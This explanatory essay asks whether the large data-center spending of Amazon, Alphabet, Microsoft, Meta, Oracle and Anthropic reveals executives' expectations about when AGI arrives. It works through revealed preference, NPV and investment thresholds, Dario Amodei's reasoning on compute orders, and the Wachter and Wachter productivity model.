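# What Corporate AI Spending Reveals About Expected AI Timelines

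## The inference from spending to belief

Corporate AI spending is what technology companies spend on data centers, the chips inside them and the equipment that powers them. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) account for most of it. Their combined capital spending is on course for nearly $800 billion in 2026, about five times the 2022 level. Many observers treat that sum as evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning, roughly, AI that matches people at most cognitive work. They reason that nobody would spend this much without expecting AGI soon. People in the field call such an expectation a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. Inferring timelines from spending resembles older arguments in economics, and two simpler examples of those arguments make the inference easier to judge.

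### From tastes to beliefs

Economists often infer people's preferences from what they choose rather than what they say, a method called revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 as a way to build the theory of consumer demand without reference to consumers' mental states. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on one item, coffee costs $9 and tea costs $8. If she buys the coffee, she reveals that she prefers it, because she could have bought the tea. If coffee had cost $11, she could not have afforded it, so buying tea would not have shown which she prefers. Her choices can also be tested for consistency. If she buys coffee one week and tea the next, with the same money and the same prices, either her tastes have changed or she never had the stable ranking that the method assumes.

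Inferring a belief from a purchase is harder than inferring a taste. A homeowner who pays $2,000 a year for a policy that would pay out $200,000 after a flood need not expect a flood. In average money terms, the policy is worth its price whenever the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 2,000/200,000, or 1%, so she can buy it while being 98% sure that the house will stay dry. We cannot even infer that she puts the chance above 1%, since she may simply hate risk, or her mortgage lender may require the policy. The coffee purchase depended only on tastes, but the insurance purchase depends on both a taste and a belief, and one observed choice is not enough to determine both.

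### What the companies buy, and who pays

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. How long these assets last affects what the spending implies about a company's beliefs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of these companies' spending, quotes Alphabet's split for technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About 65% went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35% to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Microsoft put about three quarters of that quarter's capex into short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a Chinese report on its results.

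Companies also secure capacity without buying it outright. They lease buildings and machines for a term of years or sign commitments to buy later, and much of this stays out of the current year's capex. Alphabet ended September 2026 with $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, chiefly leases that had not yet begun. The total is more than five times its capex for the year, though it covers energy and inventory as well as computing capacity. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) notes that these commitments and obligations extend past 2031. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Microsoft's leases not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

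Most of the capex comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train frontier models, rent much of their computing power, so other companies' accounts reflect their plans. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 figure for Amazon partly on capacity commitments of 2 gigawatts for OpenAI and 5 gigawatts for Anthropic. This complicates the inference, because a hyperscaler's spending may reveal the labs' beliefs more than its own. Neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, are much smaller. Four of them (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda), together with Elon Musk's xAI, spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, which the totals below exclude.

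The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The figures for 2022 to 2025 and the 2027 forecasts come from Wachter and Wachter. The 2026 figures are the companies' October guidance as Fitzgerald lists it, except for Oracle's. Oracle's figure is its actual spending in the fiscal year to May 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*).

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | 2027 (forecast) |
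|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | about 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 56 (actual) | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 776–796 | 1,090 |

Some of these figures are rough. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027 when Wachter and Wachter wrote in June 2026, so they based their forecasts on contracts, leases and revenue plans. The Microsoft row exaggerates the increase from 2025 to 2026 because the 2025 entry covers the fiscal year to June 2025, while the 2026 entry covers the calendar year. The two entries probably also count different things, since CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports $34.9 billion for July to September 2025 alone, more than half of the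 table's figure for the whole preceding year. Some of the spending is not on AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Subtracting the 2022 total as a crude baseline for ordinary business leaves roughly $620 to $640 billion for 2026.

In their October statements, most of the companies forecast further increases in spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta (2026) raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by the same amount, and Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) attributes the cut to outside suppliers who delivered computing capacity late. Such delays can change a company's spending forecast without any change in its beliefs about AI. The exception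 was Oracle (2026), which expects capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029. It promised to raise no more than another $20 billion from investors through fiscal 2030, and in early November it filed to raise the full amount, half in bonds and half in shares.

By then investors had become uneasy. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the five companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. It also cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, in which 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months.

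### Discount rates and net present value

A data center costs money now and earns it later, so any inference from the decision to build one requires comparing sums at different dates. Investors make this comparison using a discount rate, which is the yearly return they require. At a rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. The effect compounds, so $100 due in three years is worth about $75 today, and $100 due in twenty years is worth about $15.

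Net present value (NPV) is a project's expected future income, discounted to today, minus its cost. For a project that costs C today and brings in R in each year t, at discount rate r:

$$\mathrm{NPV} = -C + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{R_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

If a cluster of servers costs $100 million and earns $30 million a year, after running costs, for six years, that income is worth about $131 million today at a 10% discount rate. The net present value (NPV) is about $31 million, so the company should build. At a 20% discount rate, the income is worth just under $100 million and the project roughly breaks even. In the standard account, a company builds when the NPV is positive, so an observer who sees it build concludes that its managers expected enough income to make it positive.

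### The inference at full strength

The best case for inferring short timelines from the spending starts with what the executives who approve it know. They see order books, and in some companies unreleased models, that outsiders do not. The scale is also far beyond routine. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' 2026 capex at 2.4% of American GDP, against a peak of roughly 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. And the companies keep spending despite the financial strain. By Fitzgerald's count, combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell by 70% in a year at the four largest spenders, to $62 billion over twelve months. Alphabet's shares dropped 12% in one day after its October results, their worst day ever according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

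Servers bought in 2026 will be near the end of their accounting lives by 2032, so most of the return on them has to come before then. If AI like today's cannot earn that return, the executives must be counting on much more capable AI within about six years.

A great deal hangs on that "if", and the server example shows how much. Suppose ordinary customers will pay only $20 million a year for the cluster instead of $30 million. At a 10% discount rate the NPV is now about minus $13 million, and a company that builds anyway must expect some further gain. Say AGI, if it arrived in the third year, would bring a one-off gain of $100 million. The project then breaks even when the managers give that event a probability of about 17%. So the decision to build would reveal a belief, though a weaker one than "AGI in three years": as with the flood policy, it sets a minimum probability. If ordinary customers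 will pay the full $30 million, the minimum is zero and the decision reveals nothing about AGI at all. Outsiders see the building and must guess at the income the managers expected. (Wachter and Wachter start from a similar break-even condition, though their formal model estimates a jump in productivity, with no date for AGI.)

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also make this inference in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of forecasting methods from the research organization RAND. (Language models drafted the text, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They treat the big companies' investment as "an implicit forecast" alongside expert surveys and prediction markets, and define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Their main evidence is the scale of the investment. The Cyc knowledge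 base, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, received about $500 million over a decade, and companies now spend several hundred times that in a year. They call this "skin in the game" that earlier waves of enthusiasm lacked.

The comparison with Cyc is rather favorable to the inference, since it sets one research project against a whole industry's construction budget. Telecommunications in the 1990s is a closer but less favorable match. Those companies also had a lot of money at stake, and they were betting on ordinary growth in traffic.

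Sarma and colleagues caution that this inference can be circular. The companies that invest most are often the ones with the boldest public timelines, so a chief executive's forecast and budget should not count as independent evidence. They also note that a company may spend because it would be ruined if a rival reached transformative AI first, even if it has not concluded that such AI is close. This possibility weakens the inference but does not rule it out, since the fear makes sense only for someone who gives the event some chance.

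The remaining caveat is that a handful of very rich companies may have few other attractive places to put their money. In September 2025, when five technology giants held nearly $400 billion in cash, Axios' *What AI's spending boom is really buying* argued that data centers looked like a useful place to put some of it, since the companies would still have computing assets if AI disappointed. The spare-cash explanation now fits less well. PYMNTS found that only Microsoft covered its capex from operating cash in the latest quarter. Oracle is not looking for somewhere to put idle money, since its longest new bonds carry yields typical of junk-rated debt, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*.

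### Three things the spending might show

Talk of what the companies "believe" tends to run together three different beliefs, any of which could justify a large budget.

Executives who see strong demand for today's AI will build capacity to meet it, whatever they think about AGI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it.

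Someone who expects larger training runs to keep producing better and more saleable models has a reason to build computing capacity ahead of demand, whether they think AGI is five years away, forty years away, or too vague a term to date.

**An expected date for AGI** is the only one of these beliefs that is a timeline. Companies that hold it are usually confident in compute too, but confidence in compute doesn't imply an expected date for AGI.

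The companies' own statements mix all of these. In 2025 Axios listed their stated reasons as training models on the path to AGI or "superintelligence", running those models for customers, and helping the United States against China. In October 2026 Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in the results of Amazon and Alphabet, the two largest spenders, while Mark Zuckerberg opened Meta's with a promise of "personal superintelligence for everyone". Meta has the smallest 2026 budget of the four biggest spenders, so the companies that talk most about superintelligence do not obviously spend the most. Word counts are weak evidence, though, and executives facing nervous shareholders have good reason to talk about revenue.

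### How much more probable?

Each of these beliefs could produce the spending, so the spending is evidence for short timelines only if it is more probable under short timelines than under long ones. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second.

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{this spending} \mid \text{executives expect AGI in 3 years})}{P(\text{this spending} \mid \text{executives expect AGI in 20 years})}$$

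An observer multiplies her prior odds by this ratio to get her new odds. Suppose she considers only these two hypotheses and gives the three-year one a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the spending had a 90% chance of occurring under short timelines and a 60% chance under long ones, the ratio is 1.5, and her 20% should rise to about 27%. If the chance under long timelines were only 9%, the ratio would be 10, and her 20% should rise to about 71%. The two results differ only because of the chance of the spending under long timelines, which people who cite the spending as proof seldom try to estimate.

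This spending is evidence that executives expect AGI soon to the extent that it is more probable if they expect AGI in three years than if they expect it in twenty. The evidence is weaker if executives would have reasons to build at this pace even while expecting a twenty-year wait, or if those who expect AGI soon would have reasons to hold back.

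## Separating beliefs from risk attitudes and constraints

Two companies can each spend $200 billion on data centers while disagreeing about when AGI will arrive. One may expect it soon but fear the losses if it comes late, while the other may think early arrival unlikely but be rich enough to absorb the losses. A company's investment depends on how probable it thinks success is, how large the payoff would be, how averse it is to losses, its discount rate, and how much it can buy or borrow. Outsiders see only the budget, and different combinations of these factors could produce the same one. Economists call this an identification problem, and measuring the budget more accurately does not solve it.

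*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes this problem in economics generally. A student who skips college may believe that a degree would not raise her pay, or she may expect higher pay but dislike studying. Researchers commonly get around the problem by assuming what people expect. If they assume that all students forecast their pay correctly, they will conclude that she dislikes studying, even if she skipped college only because she underestimated the pay.

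People who infer timelines from AI spending instead take the companies' preferences as given (roughly, that a company wants profit and weighs a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained) and use the spending to infer the companies' expectations. Manski's remedy was to measure expectations directly by asking people for their probabilities.

### The threshold for a large bet

Suppose a company is considering one very large order of computing capacity. With probability q the bet succeeds and the company gains G. Otherwise it loses F. A company that cares only about the average outcome invests if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

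$$qG > (1-q)F$$

Adding qF to both sides gives q(F + G) > F, so the company invests if

$$q > \frac{F}{F+G}$$

Suppose the prize G is $1 trillion. A company that would lose $1 trillion of its value if the bet failed needs q to be above 50%, while one that would lose $200 billion needs q to be above only 200/1,200, or about 17%. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its November 2026 share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A $1 trillion loss would wipe out most of a company that size, whereas a hyperscaler would probably survive a $200 billion loss.

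Suppose that two executives run companies that would each lose $1 trillion if an investment failed. One gives success a 49% chance and the other gives it 5%. Neither invests, even though one thinks success is almost ten times as likely as the other does. If their companies stood to lose only $200 billion, the 49% executive would invest and the 5% executive would not. How much a decision reveals therefore depends on which company makes it. When a company bets its existence, we learn that its managers think success is more likely than not, but when it declines, we learn very little. We learn more when a rich company declines, because its managers must put q below 17%.

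Risk attitudes and delay both move the threshold. If a company minds losing a dollar twice as much as it values gaining one, F counts double. If the prize comes only after five years, the company has to discount it. At a 10% discount rate, $1 trillion in five years is worth about $621 billion today, and at 20% it is worth about $402 billion.

| Possible loss | How the company treats the bet | q must exceed |
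|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Cares about the average outcome, prize comes at once | 50% |
| $200 billion | Cares about the average outcome, prize comes at once | 17% |
| $200 billion | Counts losses double | 29% |
| $200 billion | Prize comes after five years, 10% discount rate | 24% |
| $200 billion | Prize comes after five years, 20% discount rate | 33% |

An outsider who sees a company risk $200 billion would need to know its discount rate and its attitude to losses before she could say whether its managers put the chance above 17% or above 33%. She would also need to know who pays if the bet fails, because F is smaller for a company whose lenders or suppliers would absorb part of the loss. And, as with the server cluster, the threshold falls toward zero if ordinary customers would pay for the capacity anyway. (The formula also assumes that the company must decide now. A company that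 could wait and learn more might hold off even with q above the threshold.)

### If money is worth more after AGI

With enough data, an outsider could partly separate an executive's beliefs from his attitude to risk by watching how he bets on things with known odds, such as coin flips, measuring how much he dislikes losing, and correcting for it. But the correction fails if a dollar is worth more to him in some outcomes than in others. Economists call this state-dependent utility, and Edi Karni has studied since the 1980s how far choices can reveal probabilities in such cases.

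AGI is a plausible case of it. An executive might think that money will matter enormously after AGI arrives, because it will buy a share in the most important technology in history. Or he might think that money will hardly matter, because goods will be so abundant. Let p be his probability that AGI arrives by some date, and let w be the worth to him of a dollar if it does, relative to a dollar if it does not. When he considers a bet on AGI, the odds he acts on are

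$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times w$$

An executive with p = 50% who values a dollar equally whether or not AGI arrives (w = 1) acts on even odds. So does one with p = 10% who values a dollar nine times as much if AGI arrives, and one with p = 90% who values it a ninth as much. All three would accept and refuse exactly the same bets on AGI. It isn't obvious how much this matters for companies, since most shareholders presumably want money in every outcome. It matters more where founders control the company and care about what happens after AGI for reasons other than profit.

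### Amodei's trillion-dollar order

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described such a decision in unusual detail in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that is at least the intellectual equal of Nobel Prize winners and can do the digital work that people do. He was about 90% confident that it would arrive within ten years, and had a roughly even hunch that it would take only one to three. Patel asked why Anthropic was then presenting itself as more careful about buying compute than its competitors, since a company that really expected a country of geniuses should want the biggest data center it could get.

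Amodei replied that revenue may arrive later than the technology. A large company takes months to approve and install even a product it likes, and a drug invented by AI still has to go through trials and manufacturing. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so a company that places an order in early 2026 has to guess its revenue at the end of 2027.

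He based the guess on Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 or $10 billion in 2025. These figures are annualized, meaning that revenue at a recent rate is scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's booked revenue in those years was lower, at $41 million, $386 million and $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), but it grew about as fast.

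Two more years of tenfold growth would bring annualized revenue to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that to serve that much demand, he would have to order $1 trillion a year of compute for five years, or $5 trillion in all. The table shows what would happen to a company that had placed the order if growth fell short in the two ways he mentioned.

| Revenue growth from $10 billion | Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Annualized revenue, end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion yearly bill |
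|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

The company would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion, he said, and "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent it. If demand for AI had disappointed everywhere, the company could not count on reselling the capacity it did not need, because potential buyers would already have too much.

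Patel also suggested that if big companies were slow to adopt the geniuses, Anthropic could have them start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion a year, because each additional dollar spent on research achieves less. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion a year. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but said it wasn't enough to justify the risk of going bankrupt first.

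Suppose, with invented figures, that the trillion-dollar order would gain Anthropic $1 trillion if it paid off and destroy the company, also worth $1 trillion, if it did not. By the threshold formula, Amodei should place the order only if q, the probability that it pays off, exceeds 50%. But success requires the AI to arrive soon *and* the revenue to follow in time. If he gives the AI a 50% chance of arriving soon and the revenue a 60% chance of following in time once it does, q is 30% and he should decline. Someone who gives the AI only a 5% chance of arriving that soon, but agrees about the revenue, has a q of 3% and should decline too. Amodei can therefore hold a short timeline and still decline the order, but declining isn't evidence that he holds one.

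Patel first objected that the purchases looked too small even for the slow end of Amodei's forecast. Human wages total something like $50 trillion a year, he said, so a company that expected a country of geniuses within three years should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei declined to give figures for Anthropic and answered for the industry. He said it was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity that year and roughly tripling that annually, which would bring it to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that is $1 to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3 to $4.5 trillion in 2029, about what someone with his timeline would predict.

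Later in the interview, Patel put the objection more sharply. He said Anthropic's caution made sense to him because the country of geniuses seemed hard to build, and that everything Amodei had said about purchases was compatible with AI being ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei replied, "That's just not my view", and predicted trillions in revenue before 2030. On the slowest path he found plausible, the country of geniuses would arrive in 2028, when the industry's revenue would be in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue would take another two years to reach the trillions.

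The industry figures match his forecast mostly because they assume that an earlier growth rate would continue. Spending has since grown more slowly than threefold. The capex of the five largest companies roughly doubled in 2026, and the forecasts by Wachter and Wachter imply a rise of about 40% in 2027. These figures hardly refute his forecast, since they measure dollars rather than gigawatts, cover only five companies, and rely on forecasts from June for 2027. A more basic problem is that industry totals reflect the plans of many companies besides Amodei's. He said he had the impression that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet", in which case their orders may not reflect a worked-out forecast.

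Patel's point about the ten-year timeline therefore still holds. Amodei started from a revenue trend, and that revenue had grown without AGI (he said himself that he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI"). A person who expected AGI in the late 2030s could have extrapolated from the same three years of revenue and placed the same order. Only Amodei's statements about the future distinguish him from that person. For the same reason, critics can't use his caution as proof that he privately expects a long wait.

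### How the forecast turned out

Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came surprisingly close to the tenfold path. The company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts its annualized revenue on that date at about $81 billion. Two more months of growth at the third quarter's rate would bring it to about $105 billion, just above the $100 billion that tenfold growth required. Growth may not continue at that rate, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, cites Anthropic's own warning that it could slow sharply. But annualized revenue was already far above the $50 billion that the fivefold path would have reached by the end of the year.

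Judging by Anthropic's present expectations, the trillion-dollar order would still have ruined the company by betting on the second year, even if Amodei was almost exactly right about the first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 as $190 to $200 billion, about a fifth of the yearly bill that would have begun at the end of 2027.

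If anything, Anthropic had bought too little compute for 2026. It reported in its IPO prospectus that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that it paid $5 billion in one quarter for short-term capacity, which costs more than capacity reserved long in advance. The accounts also fit Amodei's remark to Patel that an AI lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute and made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third, it earned $1.70 per dollar, which implies that its compute bill rose from $5.6 billion to roughly $10 billion, and it made an operating loss of $567 million.

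Anthropic's commitments for later years have grown enormously. EconoTimes puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, of which $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030. The payments to 2030 average about $106 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the order Amodei refused to place. About $70 billion comes due in the first twelve months. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised another $107.3 billion, so it could pay the first year's bill more than three times over without selling anything.

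After the first year, the risk of bankruptcy depends on customers who have promised very little. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion (70%). Its own customers can mostly cut their usage or leave at short notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, as of June, they were contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Some of the compute commitments are less binding than the total suggests, since Cape Fear Advisors finds $213.8 billion of arrangements that either carry termination rights or depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals.

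Anthropic has accepted a large risk. The threshold formula implies that its managers think it fairly probable that revenue will keep growing, but they need not expect AGI. If annualized revenue rose from $81 billion to $110 billion and stayed there, it would cover the average compute bill to 2030, though not salaries and other costs.

### Limits on spending, and cheap money

So far the company has been choosing how much to buy. Often it can't buy as much as it wants. If I* is the amount it would like to spend and L is the most it can spend, an outsider observes

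$$I = \min(I^*, L)$$

A company that wants to spend $300 billion but can find only $200 billion worth of chips spends the same as one that wanted to spend only $200 billion. When supply limits spending, the budget shows only that the company wanted to spend at least that much. Any AGI forecast we infer from that budget will be too cautious by an unknown amount.

Advanced chips, their memory, electric power, and credit can each limit spending. Amodei told Patel that $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 "can't be produced", whatever he believed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus lists delays in connecting data centers to the grid, caused by permits, lawsuits and supply problems, along with possible shortages of chips and equipment. Microsoft's lower forecast in October, which Mint blamed on late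 suppliers, shows how such a limit appears in a company's accounts.

Money does not seem to have been Anthropic's limit in 2026. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It also had customers it could not serve, which suggests that capacity was scarce or that it had ordered too cautiously a year or so earlier. Money appears to be more of a constraint for Oracle, which already borrows at junk-like rates. Its planned fall in capex may therefore have more to do with what its lenders will tolerate than with any view about AI.

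Shortages can also raise the dollar figure. If chip prices rise by 25% and a company buys the same number of chips, it spends 25% more on them with no change in its plans. An observer who looks only at dollars will think the company has grown more confident.

Cheap capital can raise spending too, and in that case the company really does build more. The server cluster that earned $30 million a year was well worth building at a 10% discount rate and only broke even at 20%, on the same forecast of income. Investors who are excited about AI demand a lower return, so more projects look worth building. A budget financed this way may tell us more about shareholders' beliefs than about executives'. (It matters who the shareholders are. The $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised included $26 billion from a group of chip companies and hyperscalers, several of which sell it computing capacity.)

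Having more money also lets a company survive a larger loss. Overbuying by $50 billion bankrupts a company with $20 billion in the bank, but a company with $200 billion survives it. A large share sale therefore lowers F, and with it the threshold, even if nobody at the company has changed their mind.

### How to tell the parts apart

The most direct method, Manski's, is to ask people what they expect and compare their answers with what they do. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) applies this method to ordinary corporate investment, using a quarterly Duke University survey in which chief financial officers forecast their own companies' earnings growth over the next twelve months. The economists matched these forecasts to the companies' investment plans and later spending. Companies whose finance chiefs expected faster earnings growth planned to invest more, and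 later did. The forecasts predicted investment even after the economists accounted for the usual explanations, such as discount rates and the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its assets. This supports efforts to infer beliefs from budgets, since it shows that beliefs affect what companies spend.

They also found that the finance chiefs made predictable mistakes. The chiefs tended to expect too much after good earnings and too little after bad earnings, as if they assumed recent results would continue. If AI executives forecast in the same way, a spending boom after three years of tenfold growth would show what they expect, but not that they know anything about the future.

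To be useful for timelines, a survey like this would instead have to ask executives for their probabilities of AGI by several dates, and for the revenue and spending their company expects in each case. A forecast of next year's earnings doesn't distinguish someone who expects AGI in 2029 from someone who expects it in 2045. Amodei's interview with Patel is valuable partly because he gave answers like these, but he gave them in public while running a company that needed investors. An anonymous survey would give executives less reason to exaggerate, but there would be few people to ask because a handful of companies account for most of the spending.

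Another approach is to compare companies that have similar prospects but very different amounts of cash, so that the difference in their spending shows the effect of cash. Such companies are hard to find, because companies usually have more cash when their prospects are better. Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) avoids this problem by studying oil companies after the price of oil collapsed in 1986. Many of them also owned businesses unrelated to oil. The collapse had not made those businesses less promising, but their parent companies cut investment in them relative to similar businesses that oil companies did not own. An observer who took that investment as a measure of belief would have wrongly concluded that the managers expected less from the businesses.

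The AI equivalent would be a company whose cash rose or fell for reasons unrelated to AI, as Meta's would if its advertising revenue collapsed. If Meta's data center spending then fell by just as much, its earlier spending had depended on available cash as well as its beliefs about AI. Borrowing to keep building would be better evidence of conviction than the spending totals.

One can also follow a single company over time. Its managers' attitude to risk probably doesn't change much from one quarter to the next, so if the company raises its orders soon after a surprising result in AI research, a change in belief is a natural explanation. Orders are more useful than spending here because spending lags behind decisions. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the compute it paid for in the first half of 2026 mostly reflects decisions made between mid-2024 and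 mid-2025. If a company changed its mind about AGI this month, its capex might not reflect that until 2028.

The method also requires other influences on spending to stay constant, and in 2026 few did. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts that in late September Reuters put Anthropic's planned spending at $518 billion or more over a decade. Six weeks later the company reported $900.9 billion. The two figures count somewhat different things, so the true increase may be smaller. Over the same few weeks, Anthropic was preparing the largest share sale on record, reporting a jump in revenue and signing new contracts to relieve a shortage of compute. Any of these could have raised its compute orders without changing when it expected AGI.

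## What investment data imply in a formal model

An outsider can't hold an executive's preferences and constraints fixed in real life, but she can fix them by assumption and solve for the belief that is left. Wachter and Wachter do this for the five largest spenders. They assume that the companies want profit, require a return of 15% a year and can raise as much money as they like at that rate. Then they ask how productive AI investment must be for the spending to break even. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, her brother, works at the investment firm Point72. (Their study is a working paper and has not been through peer review.)

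### Why a productivity jump leads to building

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's yearly output Y depends on its capital K, meaning its data centers, chips and so on, and on its productivity z:

$$Y = z^{2/3}K^{1/3}$$

Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, while doubling both capital and productivity doubles it. Productivity here includes everything that affects output except capital, such as labor. Since the model measures output in dollars, productivity would also rise if customers became willing to pay more for the same computing.

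Owning capital has two yearly costs. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, which they match to a four-year life, and investors want their 15%. So $100 of capital has to bring in $40 a year after running costs. Economists call this the user cost of capital. A company gains by building if one more dollar of capital would earn more than 40 cents a year, and loses by building if it would earn less. The extra income from that last dollar is the marginal product of capital, and companies expand until it equals the user cost:

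$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{2/3} = r + \delta = 0.15 + 0.25$$

The left side is the marginal product, r is the required return and δ is depreciation. If productivity jumps by a factor of 2.69 while capital stays the same, the marginal product rises from 40 cents to about 77 cents, and building becomes very profitable. The marginal product then falls as the companies build, returning to 40 cents once capital has also grown by a factor of 2.69. Desired capital therefore rises in proportion to productivity, so we can infer how much productivity has risen from how much capital the companies want.

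### The estimate

Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year, in which the companies' $155 billion of spending only replaced worn-out capital. At 25% depreciation, they must have owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, the companies spend $2,452 billion. In the model, they catch up with the jump, J, entirely in the first year and afterwards only replace what wears out.

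| Spending in the model | Formula ($ billions) | At the estimated J |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing old capital, 2024 | 0.25 × 620 | 155 |
| Expanding to the new level, 2024 | (J − 1) × 620 | 1,047 |
| Replacing capital, 2025 to 2027 | 3 × 0.25 × J × 620 | 1,250 |
| Total | | 2,452 |

Setting the total equal to the actual spending and solving for J gives

$$J = \frac{2{,}452/620 + 0.75}{1.75} \approx 2.69$$

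The companies therefore break even on this spending if the AI sector's productivity has risen about 2.7 times, and lose money if it has risen less.

The near-tripling of productivity applies only to the AI sector. Jessica Wachter stressed this in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), saying the paper was "potentially a little bit misunderstood on X". The one-line description of Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) could be misunderstood in the same way, because it mentions the near-tripling without specifying the AI sector. That sector made up about 3% of the economy before the jump, so even a near-tripling adds only about 5% to GDP.

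At a user cost of 40%, the enlarged capital stock of about $1,670 billion has to earn roughly $670 billion a year, up from about $250 billion in 2022. The model can't determine whether ordinary customers will pay that much, so the inference to AGI still depends on an outside estimate of demand.

### How much the estimate moves

Most of the inputs are uncertain, and several matter. Readers can try their own in Jessica Wachter's spreadsheet, the *AI transition calculator*. The table applies the same formula to other inputs, except in the last row, which comes from Wachter and Wachter's May 2026 slides.

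| Change to the inputs | Implied productivity jump |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| October guidance for 2026, at its midpoint of $786 billion | 2.7 |
| 2027 spending stays at the paper's 2026 level of $755 billion | 2.4 |
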